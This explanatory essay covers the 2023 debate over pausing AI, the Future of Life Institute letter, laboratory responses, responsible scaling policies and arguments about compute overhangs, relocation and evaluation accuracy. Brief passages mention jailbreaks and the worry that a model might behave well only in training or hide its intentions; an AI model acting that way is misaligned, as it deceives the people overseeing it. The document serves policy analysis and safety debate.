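# Responsible scaling policies and the 2023 debate over pausing AI

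## The 2023 call for a pause and the scaling policies that followed

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a public document in which a company that builds advanced AI systems states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would have to stop until those safeguards improve. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the idea forward in September 2023. Six months earlier, an open letter had asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training more powerful systems, without waiting for test results. Both proposals respond to the worry that AI could become dangerous faster than anyone learns to contain it, but they differ on when a halt should begin.

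The worry arose from a method called scaling. Developers had found that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, become more capable when trained with more computing power. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought such a model to a mass audience in November 2022, and the company released a stronger one, GPT-4, in March 2023. Its rivals were building their own systems, and a developer could not know in detail what a larger model would be able to do until it had trained one.

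### The terms of the March letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, organised the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March, a week before most of the press coverage. In it, the institute and its co-signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of any AI system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly.

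The signatories also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In parallel, developers would help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm that AI causes, and publicly fund safety research. To support their case, the signatories cited OpenAI's February statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come.

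On 31 March the Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It explained that its request was narrow. Other AI research could continue, existing products could stay on the market, and only a very small number of developers were able to do the work it wanted paused. The letter had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute suggested one possible measure, the total computation used in a training run, with a pause on runs above some threshold. As a precedent, it cited scientists' decision to halt experiments with recombinant DNA until the Asilomar conference of 1975 settled rules for them. It also conceded that its wider programme would take longer than six months.

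The letter called for a pause of at least six months to develop shared protocols, but it set no condition for ending the pause. If six months had passed without agreement on the protocols, it would have been unclear from the letter whether the laboratories should resume training or keep waiting.

Staff at the institute wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profit groups. Everyone else saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565. The early lists deserve some caution because the letter had leaked before its release and pranksters had added false names. The institute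 said it had since dealt with this problem at the top of the list. A few research scientists at Google's DeepMind signed, but the institute's selection of prominent signatories includes no executive from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### How the laboratories replied

On 30 March, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had said little in response to the letter calling for a pause, while outside commentators were saying a great deal, much of it hostile. The next day, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, discussed the letter on a podcast. According to *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023), he liked its spirit and wanted regulation, but would not commit to a pause. Asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he answered: "But if others aren't doing that, so what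 does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. Microsoft declined to comment.

The institute had guessed that the laboratories would welcome a pause but felt unable to stop alone. Pichai's answer fits the second half of that guess well, but he did not make clear whether he would have wanted a pause that applied to everyone.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the letter on 13 April, speaking by video to an audience at MIT. He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He added that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5, which it was not doing and would not do "for some time". Business Insider quoted him as agreeing with "parts of the thrust" of the letter, and he pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training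 and releasing it. He also objected that the letter left out other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4, which raised safety issues of their own. The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which connected the model to the internet and to other software (*GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023).

At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Altman went further and said that OpenAI had no plans to begin training GPT-5 within the next six months. If so, the company would meet the letter's main demand until well after the minimum pause would have ended. But OpenAI had no larger training run to cancel, had not agreed to a pause, and offered no way to verify one. Google meanwhile continued developing Gemini, which The Decoder expected to become Google's most powerful system later that year.

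On 30 May, many leading figures who had not signed the March letter signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The 22-word statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Altman's name was near the top, although he had criticised the March letter for lacking nuance. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too. They gave up little by signing, because the statement contained no request that anyone stop doing anything. After May it was hard to claim that the leading companies dismissed the danger, but it was still unclear what remedy they would accept.

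### Those who wanted a halt and those who did not

Some people thought six months was far too short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, refused to sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) called the proposed moratorium better than none but thought that the signatories understated the danger and were "asking for too little to solve it". He wanted a shutdown with no end date. In May the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigned for developers to be allowed to train powerful general systems only if they could guarantee safety.

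Critics of a pause were less unified. Some thought that concern about catastrophic capabilities was premature, and that researchers would need to build more advanced systems before they could understand the threats. Others, including Nora Belrose, took the risks seriously but objected to the remedy. Belrose opened *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), her 16 September contribution to an online debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, by calling a successful global pause unlikely and the means of enforcing one dangerous in themselves. A third group, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, refused to take sides and complained that talk of future superhuman machines drew attention away from the harm existing systems were already doing.

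On a podcast on 6 October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the two ends of this range: people who would build and release everything as fast as possible, and people who would stop, for a fixed time or indefinitely. He said he had some sympathy for the fear behind a stop, but that the position "doesn't make much sense to me either". A commenter later transcribed the passage beneath the forum post *RSPs are pauses done right*. Anthropic had already published its alternative, a responsible scaling policy, before the podcast.

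### What an RSP contains

Anthropic's policy, issued in September, sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a range of capabilities with the safeguards they required. ARC Evals described the general idea on 26 September in a text now available as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. It defines an RSP as specifying the level of capability a developer is prepared to handle with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to deploy or scale further until those measures improve. "Scaling" here includes better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) as well as bigger training runs. An RSP would therefore cover the kind of plugins The Decoder thought Altman had in mind, which the March letter did not cover.

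ARC Evals wanted a good policy to have five components:

- Limits: the specific observations about dangerous capabilities which would show, or strongly suggest, that further scaling is unsafe.
- Protections: the parts of the developer's current safeguards that it needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: the procedures by which it would promptly catch early warnings that a model is nearing a limit.
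- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes a limit and protections cannot catch up quickly, and how cautiously it would treat that model in the meantime.
- Accountability: how it makes sure that staff carry out the policy as intended, how outsiders can verify this and criticise the policy, and how it avoids changing the text in a rushed or opaque way.

The page's bioweapons example shows how the parts work together. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous pathogen today, but few people have that expertise. Some biologists had argued that a language model might supply it by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail. If a developer's tests found that a model could do this, ARC Evals would require two safeguards. First, no user, whether a customer or an employee, should be able to get the model's help with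 a bioweapon. The developer might prevent this through monitoring, restrictions on use, or training the model to refuse very reliably. Second, the developer's information security must be good enough to keep malicious actors from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because they could then run the model without the developer's restrictions.

A developer that cannot prevent misuse of the model must not deploy it, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and develop no more models with such capabilities until its security is sufficient. If it can prevent both, it may continue, which matters because ARC Evals expected the same capabilities to bring large benefits, for instance in medical research.

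In the example, ARC Evals says that strong security must be in place before it is safe to build such a model, but the developer learns what the model can do by testing it, and by then the weights exist. An RSP can only solve this timing problem if the evaluations give early warning, from a weaker model or partway through training. ARC Evals admitted that the science of such tests was very new, and that nobody could be sure of finding measures that detected real warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

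For some capabilities, it thought no existing safeguard would be close to adequate. If an AI system could cause human extinction, or automate AI research and so speed up the arrival of a system that could, a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause. In principle, an RSP could therefore lead to a pause as long as many campaigners wanted, but only after a test had found dangerous capabilities.

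### Three kinds of pause, and the posts of October

Distinguishing three kinds of pause makes that autumn's disputes easier to follow. A moratorium, or unconditional pause, halts frontier training immediately, without waiting for any test result. A partial pause covers only some countries, companies or inputs, as when a government bans large training runs but lets chip production continue. A conditional pause starts only if a stated condition is met, such as a dangerous capability appearing before its safeguards are ready. The March signatories asked for a moratorium, though a response from only some governments would have produced a partial pause. Under RSPs, companies promise a conditional pause.

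Advocates of RSPs made their fullest case on internet forums in October, and several declared ties to Anthropic. Evan Hubinger opened *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023), posted on 14 October, by stating that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He had previously spent three years at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had spent months helping to get such policies adopted. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), posted on 27 October, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. On its page, METR thanks Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language, and credits much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded ARC Evals' parent organisation.

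None of this makes their arguments wrong, and both men disclosed it at the top of the page. But the circle was small, and agreement among its members is weaker evidence for RSPs than agreement among strangers would have been.

ARC Evals had first presented RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground". Some readers worried that others would take this to mean that ARC Evals considered company policies a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate, reliably observed global pause. On 26 October, ARC Evals revised the page to say that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks and that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It added in a note that its staff held differing views on pausing.

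The revision came six days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November. That day, about seven months after the letter, Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) reported that there had been no moratorium on AI development. But Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had already discussed responsible scaling in a speech, and a California state senator had done so in a press release.

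## Arguments that an immediate moratorium would backfire

Belrose thought that immediately halting frontier training would make a catastrophe more likely. In the September debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, she gave three reasons: a halt would deprive safety researchers of the models they need to study, lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, and push development into places with weaker rules.

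Belrose also argued that supporters of a pause bear the burden of proof. Governments do not pause most new technologies, she reasoned, so supporters must show that the benefits of pausing AI clearly and significantly outweigh the drawbacks. A reader replying to her on the forum LessWrong rejected the comparison, writing that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe and that anyone who thinks AI carries a significant one has already met most of the burden. That seems right, but it only justifies some strong measure. A moratorium is a good choice only if it lowers the risk, which Belrose denied.

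### Safety research without stronger models

Belrose argued that alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, depends on feedback because nobody gets a complex system right the first time and researchers must repeatedly find and correct faults. During a moratorium, they could do this only with models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought GPT-4 was already so well aligned that it was hard to imagine much improvement, and she attributed its "jailbreaks", in which users trick a model into saying something harmful, to a lack of robustness. She concluded that the field would stall and that plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

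Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Alignment researchers then had no general system to experiment on, so they did theoretical work, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. She thought this had done very little good and possibly some harm.

Karnofsky disagreed with Belrose about what was left to learn, writing in his October post that the best models of 2023 were already good enough for researchers to learn a huge amount by studying them. The historical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because researchers in a moratorium would still have GPT-4 and less capable models, which their predecessors lacked. A commenter under Belrose's essay doubted that anyone could tell how well GPT-4 was aligned, arguing that researchers with the tools of the time could not reliably distinguish a model that would behave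 well in any reasonable setting from one that had learned to behave well only in its training setting.

Belrose answered such doubts by calling neural networks "white boxes", because developers can read and change every number inside them. The standard training method adjusts these numbers to improve performance, and she expected it to weaken any secret plan that did not help the model score well. But developers would have the same access to GPT-4 during a halt, so if she was right, they could keep making progress without a larger model.

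Her argument is stronger for faults that might appear only in models more capable than GPT-4, since nobody can study those faults before such models exist. Even then, it supports delaying a halt rather than ruling one out. Another contributor to the September debate accepted that researchers need strong models and recommended a conditional pause, which would start later and so give them better models to study.

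### The overhang argument in numbers

An overhang is a stock of unused hardware or methods that builds up during a halt and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Belrose's argument about hardware runs as follows:

- Governments would probably restrict the training of AI models but not the development of chips, because consumer electronics and many other industries need the same chips.
- Chips would therefore keep improving. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance a buyer got per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, which would mean a 16-fold gain in ten years.
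- If the halt ended all at once, developers could immediately use the better hardware to train much stronger models.
- So capabilities would jump, and people would have less time to notice faults and correct them.

Belrose thought that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI lay in jumps like this, so for her the last step was decisive.

Her growth rate is for the computing power a dollar buys. The performance of the machines that train the largest models has grown faster, because companies have also spent more on them. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. Each year the leading machines had about 1.6 times as many chips as the year before, and each chip was about 1.6 times as powerful.

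Suppose a government bans large training runs but doesn't restrict chips. If the computing power of the leading clusters keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, after *t* years it will be 2.5 to the power *t* times what it was at the start. The table compares this with two slower growth rates.

| What continues during the halt | After six months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
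| Leading clusters grow as before (2.5 times a year) | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 15.6 times |
| Chips improve, but clusters gain no extra chips (1.6 times a year) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 4.1 times |
| Performance per dollar improves and spending is flat (doubling every 2.5 years) | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |

For comparison, Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a 1.6-fold increase takes a little under four months, and a 15.6-fold increase takes a little under two years. The six-month pause that the March letter asked for would therefore have allowed only a small jump in computing power when it ended. A three-year halt would have allowed a much more serious jump, equal to about two years of ordinary growth.

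The calculation leaves out several factors that would make the jump smaller, including that capabilities grow more slowly than computing power. Belrose cited the sharply diminishing returns to extra computing power as one reason sudden jumps are unlikely by default. Returns would also diminish after a halt, so a 16-fold increase in computing power would bring much less than a 16-fold increase in capability.

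The sum also depends on companies continuing to buy chips at the same rate. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better infrastructure, which produces more capable systems, which attract users and more investment. A halt would break this cycle by preventing more capable systems. Spending would probably not collapse, because companies could still earn money from existing products, but a result between the first two rows of the table seems more likely than the first row.

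Unused computing power also does not always lead to a jump. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. Companies use much of that capacity for experiments and for serving customers, but the gap existed without any halt and was larger than what a six-month halt would add.

Without a halt, the clusters would have grown just as large, but developers would have used them along the way to train intermediate models that people could have studied and got used to. The loss of those models has to be weighed against the extra time to prepare safeguards, and the table cannot show which is worth more.

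A government could soften the jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Belrose accepted that ending the pause gradually would help, but said the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that politicians would produce a carefully planned schedule.

A halt that covered hardware would address the problem more directly. Karnofsky's ideal pause would be global and would stop work on making general AI systems more capable, production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and research on algorithms that could contribute significantly to more capable systems. Without new chips, a developer could enlarge its cluster only by pooling existing chips, and the figures in the table would stay close to 1. If factories kept making current chips and only the design of better ones stopped, the number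 of chips in a cluster could still grow by a factor of 1.6 a year, or about fourfold over three years.

But such a halt would be expensive. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Ryan Greenblatt argued that a hardware pause lasting more than ten years would probably mean dismantling companies like Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, and would badly hurt TSMC, which manufactures them. He thought the public might support a pause on scaling but not the job losses and stock market fall that this damage would cause. Another commenter replied that much would depend on the details, since a government requirement to put monitoring devices in chips would also create new work for the same companies.

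### The search for a historical precedent

If pausing a technology normally causes an overhang, there should be past examples. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in December 2023 by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes a search for them in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The graphs came from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies that the group had compiled earlier. The researcher looked for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, then rapid growth back towards the old trend because an important input had kept improving during the pause.

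The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 and did not properly resume until 1963, while engines continued to improve. Jet engines, developed for military aircraft, became widely available to private buyers after 1958. Once a jet-powered car took the record in 1963, speeds rose extremely quickly for two years, but they did not quite return to the earlier trend, and another pause followed.

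Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but their pause was technical, because one generation of cable needed three changes to work at once, while most had needed one. Prohibition in the United States is a closer comparison, because the government banned alcohol in 1920 and fully reversed the ban in 1933, while industry in general was becoming more efficient. AI Impacts found no usable price data for those years, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

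Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* discussed the size of navies between the world wars. One conceded that something like an overhang might have happened in the American navy, but said that it had not happened in those of the other great powers and that the size of a navy depends more on international tensions than on technology.

AI Impacts suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. A ban also discourages investors and talented people, who may not come back when it ends. And if the banned technology was a major source of demand for its most important input, progress on that input slows too. This last reason applies well to AI, which is one of the main markets for the chips it uses, but not to jet-powered racing cars, since jet engines were developed for other uses.

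An overhang could still follow an AI pause. The search found few cases in which a government paused a technology and then released it, so the lack of overhangs among them is only moderate evidence against one. AI Impacts itself still considers an overhang "bad and plausible", although it does not expect one by default.

### Better methods on limited hardware

The figures in the table also leave out improvements in training methods, which could make the jump larger. A campaigner for an indefinite global pause conceded during the September debate that if algorithms kept improving while computing power did not increase, the next large training run might produce a dangerously capable model without warning. Researchers have since tried to measure how far methods can improve when hardware is limited.

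In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued through a halt in which clusters also grew 2.5-fold a year, the two rates would multiply, giving developers the equivalent of 2.7 times their original computing power after six months and more than 400 times after three years. The three-year figure would make the overhang argument very strong, so it matters whether methods would keep improving at the usual rate during a halt.

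Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in the main phase of training two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the paper that introduced each one to estimate how much computing power it had taken to develop. Researchers limited to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or to the total computation used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, could have developed about half of them. He concluded that limits on computing power alone would be unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. A ban on training anything larger than GPT-4 would leave researchers with much more than eight chips, so it would probably block even fewer innovations.

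The analysis may understate how much computation innovation requires. It covers only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts, and many of the papers did not include the large-scale tests that show whether a method still works in a big model. On the other hand, researchers with less computing power would probably learn to use it more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, strict limits might slow progress by 2028, although they would have to be 10 to 100 times below what the leading developers used in 2025.

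*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) addresses the same question by separating innovations that depend on large amounts of computing power from those that do not. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is in the first group. FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out one of the transformer's main calculations, helps even when computing resources are very limited, as do several changes to the network's design. The paper concludes that AI could keep improving under hardware controls.

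But improvements of this kind may be small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and found that most of the innovations made training less than twice as efficient. Even allowing generously for untested innovations, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

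Much of the rest seems to come from methods that become more valuable as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They estimate that switching to the transformer and better balancing model size with training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The exact share is uncertain because they extrapolated it from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards.

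The two findings are compatible, because an idea can take little compute to discover and still be useful only in large models. According to Barnett, the inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. Researchers might well find another idea like that during a halt, but they would see only a small part of its benefit until large training runs resumed. Progress would look slow during the halt, and part of the jump afterwards would be unexpected. For this reason, it makes sense that Karnofsky's ideal pause includes algorithms, but restricting them would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large clusters.

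### Moving the work abroad

Belrose did not expect every country able to build powerful AI to join a pause, because each would have a great deal to gain, economically and militarily, by refusing to sign or by cheating. She expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories outside the pausing countries, often working remotely, and illegal laboratories inside those countries to rent computing power abroad. Governments outside the pause would try to get ahead. People who cared less about safety would continue the work, and as they caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to resume quickly, which would make an overhang worse.

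How fast a pause would push AI development abroad depends partly on where the computing power is. Pilz and colleagues found that in March 2025 about 75% of the computing power in their dataset was in the United States and about 15% was in China, although they estimate that the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total. If American capacity had then stood still while China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would have had about a third as much as the United States after six months and would have caught up after about 21 months. This is a rough guide, because the growth rate comes from individual clusters and is weak evidence of whether a country under export controls could sustain it. It suggests that relocation is a weak objection to a six-month pause but a much stronger one to a pause of several years by the United States alone.

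Defenders of a pause replied that they were not asking for one country to act alone. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger (2023) agreed with David Manheim that the aim should be a multilateral agreement between countries and international corporations. Others described a national pause as a stopgap that would give governments time to reach such an agreement. Belrose answered that calling a national pause a stopgap was no reason to assume it would lead to a global pause, and asked whether a national pause that failed to do so would be worse than nothing.

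Belrose was right to stress the question of whether other countries would join a moratorium, and the LessWrong reader who disputed her burden of proof also thought the debate depended on it. But much of her confidence that they would refuse came from a comparison with the race to build nuclear weapons. She dismissed the treaty banning chemical weapons as a precedent because AI would be far more useful. That usefulness is a good reason to expect difficult negotiations, but it matters less if governments come to believe that they could lose control of the technology, because they would then value it less. Belrose thought it unlikely that every government would be persuaded of this risk.

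### A short pause that becomes permanent

Belrose objected to enforcing a global pause because the authority needed for it could become a permanent tyranny. She referred readers to Matthew Barnett for the details. Barnett was unsure about a brief pause and worried that it might not stay brief. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

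He argued that temporary bans can outlast their original purpose, as when Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which the government intended to last three months, became part of a plan to close every plant. He added that people with other motives, such as protecting their jobs, might defend the ban once it existed. And if the ban could end only after companies proved that a system was safe, they might fail to do so for decades, because no known test could rule out that a model was hiding its intentions.

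A long ban would become harder to enforce as hardware and algorithms improved and more people could afford to train a powerful model. Barnett calculated that if governments made computer hardware about ten times as expensive, falling costs might cancel out the increase within a decade. He concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, and that the evidence for a coming catastrophe was not strong enough to justify one.

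AI Impacts supports his view that bans tend to last. Its researcher notes that those who win a temporary ban are usually still there to defend it when it is due to end, while the industry that opposes it has lost money and influence. But after the recombinant DNA halt, the precedent that the March letter's organisers preferred, scientists resumed most of the work following Asilomar, under strict guidelines. The rules remained tighter than before the halt. Many supporters of an AI pause would consider that outcome a success.

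The claim that a lasting ban would lead to a police state is less convincing. Barnett thought enforcement would require extreme surveillance because he expected chips and algorithms to keep improving until almost anyone could train a dangerous model. Governments could slow this by restricting chip production and some research, which would be costly but would not require them to watch every citizen. They might also abandon an unenforceable ban long before it led to tyranny. One commenter thought that most states and their citizens would rather end a pause than accept totalitarian rule.

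This objection is in some tension with the overhang argument, because a single pause cannot both end suddenly, as a large jump would require, and become a permanent ban. Both dangers are real, and Barnett suggested that fear of a jump might lead governments to keep extending the halt. But anyone adding up the risks of a pause should not count both in full.

### Partial pauses and the charge of crying wolf

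Karnofsky shared some of these worries although, if the decision were his, the world would have paused at once. His difficulty was that a campaign for a global pause might produce something much weaker. He listed four possible results:

- Some countries would pause and others would not, and many researchers would move to continue their work.
- Governments would temporarily ban large training runs, but not better algorithms, improvements to finished models or the expansion of hardware.
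- The rules would have so many loopholes that they relied on developers' honesty, so cautious people would leave the field and less cautious ones would race ahead.
- Governments would pass no rules, or badly aimed ones that restricted the use of large models but not their training, and cautious people would drop out all the same.

In the second case, he feared extraordinarily fast progress once the ban ended. He thought it might end too early because, if no disaster occurred during the halt, people might decide that its advocates had "cried wolf". They would then be less willing to listen when a more dangerous model appeared. Since a society may not agree to stop more than once, it would be a mistake to use up that chance on models that turned out to be harmless.

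This argument is hard to answer completely, because a pause would likely be uneventful whether the warning was false or the pause had worked. Advocates can protect their credibility by saying that nobody can yet rule out a disaster, rather than predicting that the next model will cause one. AI also seems unlikely to stop impressing people during or after a pause, and if it kept becoming more powerful, the original concern would look less foolish over time. A conditional pause carries the same risk, since a company whose tests keep raising false alarms will find it harder to persuade anyone to stop.

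Karnofsky thought some partial pauses could be good. He considered two, both limited to training. The first was a moratorium passed by the US Congress on training runs larger than those behind the best existing models, with broad public support and the implicit aim of keeping it until scientists have a convincing way to limit the risks. He thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, no sign of an international agreement, and no limits on chips or algorithms. The second was a halt to scaling imposed by a president through executive orders that the next administration would likely overturn, with patchy enforcement and no effect on hardware or algorithms. He thought this would be bad.

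Neither moratorium would prevent an overhang or cover other countries, so both look dangerous on Belrose's arguments. They differ in how long the halt is likely to last and how much support it has. Karnofsky hoped that a serious US law would show other governments how grave the threat was, and so help bring about the international agreement and safeguards that were missing at the start. An order that might not survive an election would show them much less, and would leave the stored-up hardware to whoever resumed first. He stressed that he had very little confidence in either judgement. Still, his judgements lend some support to Evan Hubinger's complaint that calls for a pause were often vague, because a person could support one of these moratoriums and oppose the other.

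In a comment on the post, Geoffrey Miller argued that Karnofsky was too pessimistic about the support a stronger measure could win. He said that recent surveys suggested considerable public backing for a strictly enforced global pause, and that public disapproval could achieve much of what regulation would by driving away researchers, funders and suppliers. Greenblatt's doubt about hardware applies here, because people may favour a pause in a survey but reconsider when it threatens jobs and savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, thought the leading AI companies were already too powerful for informal disapproval to slow them down much. Miller replied that they employed a few thousand people in a world of eight billion, and that almost every successful moral campaign had begun in the same informal way.

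## The claim that scaling policies were a middle ground

Karnofsky doubted that enough people would support the global pause he wanted, because people disagreed too much about the danger. He hoped they could still accept a rule without settling that disagreement first.

The argument for such a rule is that people who disagree about whether the next AI models will be dangerous may still agree on what a dangerous model would look like, for example one that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If so, they can all accept a rule that lets development continue until tests find such a model and then stops it. People who expect danger soon will expect the rule to stop development soon, while people who think the danger is imaginary will expect it never to do so.

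In September 2023, ARC Evals argued that RSPs were a middle ground between people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and want measures such as a moratorium, and people who think it is too early to worry about catastrophic capabilities. Under RSPs, developers would measure what their models could do and pause if specific dangerous capabilities emerged, rather than argue about how likely future dangers were.

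Karnofsky restated the argument a year later in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay its work if it needs more time to prepare them. He said this could be "an appealing compromise" because people who expected the capability soon would also expect important safeguards soon, while those who did not would expect the commitment to involve little more than running tests.

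### The people Karnofsky hoped to persuade

In his October 2023 post, Karnofsky described three groups who did not share his view of the risks but who he thought should support RSPs:

- People who consider the risks far off, far-fetched or ridiculous.
- People who think the risks might be real and near, but expect security and alignment research to keep up, partly because stronger models would help with that research.
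- People who think the risks are real and near but perhaps small, and who care more about things like keeping the United States ahead of other countries.

The argument works well for people who find the risks ridiculous, because they would expect the rule to restrict them very little. Those who trust safety research to keep up would expect the safeguards to be ready in time. The argument is weaker for people who want to stay ahead of other countries. They could accept that a test had found a dangerous capability and still oppose stopping, because a rival might continue. They disagree with Karnofsky about how much harm a pause would do, as well as about the probability of danger, and testing the model cannot settle the question of harm from a pause. ARC Evals tried to address this worry with a competitor clause, which in some cases would let a developer continue past its own limit because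 less careful rivals were continuing.

Karnofsky wanted a broad consensus because he thought it would make well-designed and well-enforced regulation easier to get. He did not think people had to agree on every condition at the start. Someone could accept that certain test results would justify a pause while remaining open to other reasons, and people could add conditions later. He thought the most valuable step was agreeing that the world needed to prepare for a pause at all.

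### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the compromise depends on the tests. A worried person thinks there is a 50% chance that the next model is dangerous, and a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance. Both accept the same evaluation and agree that the developer must stop if it raises an alarm.

Suppose an evaluation misses one dangerous model in five. A worried person who thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous still sees a 10% risk (50% × 20%) that the developer will go ahead with a dangerous model. A sceptic who puts the chance at 1% sees a 0.2% risk (1% × 20%). For the worried person's risk to fall to 0.2%, the evaluation could miss only one dangerous model in 250. The worried person therefore needs an extremely good test, even when a fairly poor one is enough for the sceptic.

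Tests can also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly flags one safe model in ten, the two people should believe the following:

| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous, before the test | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it | 10% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the test raises an alarm | 45% | 11% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous, after an alarm | 89% | 7% |
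| Chance that the model is dangerous, after a clean result | 18% | 0.2% |

They agree on the rule but would disagree about what the result means. After an alarm, the sceptic thinks there is a 93% chance that the developer has stopped work on a safe model. An alarm could convince the sceptic that the model was more likely dangerous than safe only if the test flagged no more than about one safe model in 125.

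A developer can usually make a test miss fewer dangerous models by letting it flag more safe ones. One reader of ARC Evals' original page pointed out that a properly cautious standard would therefore look excessive to most people, making it harder to win their support. Another objected that developers could respond only to the risks they noticed. This reader thought that, without a much better understanding of AI models, tests could show that a model was dangerous but not that it was safe.

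### What ARC Evals changed in October

When ARC Evals revised its page on 26 October 2023, it replaced "a pragmatic middle ground" with "broad appeal". It now said it intended RSPs to appeal to both camps, and no longer placed them between the two. It also added a condition to its summary of the argument, that RSPs should stop development in the right cases "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" METR still hosts the revised page.

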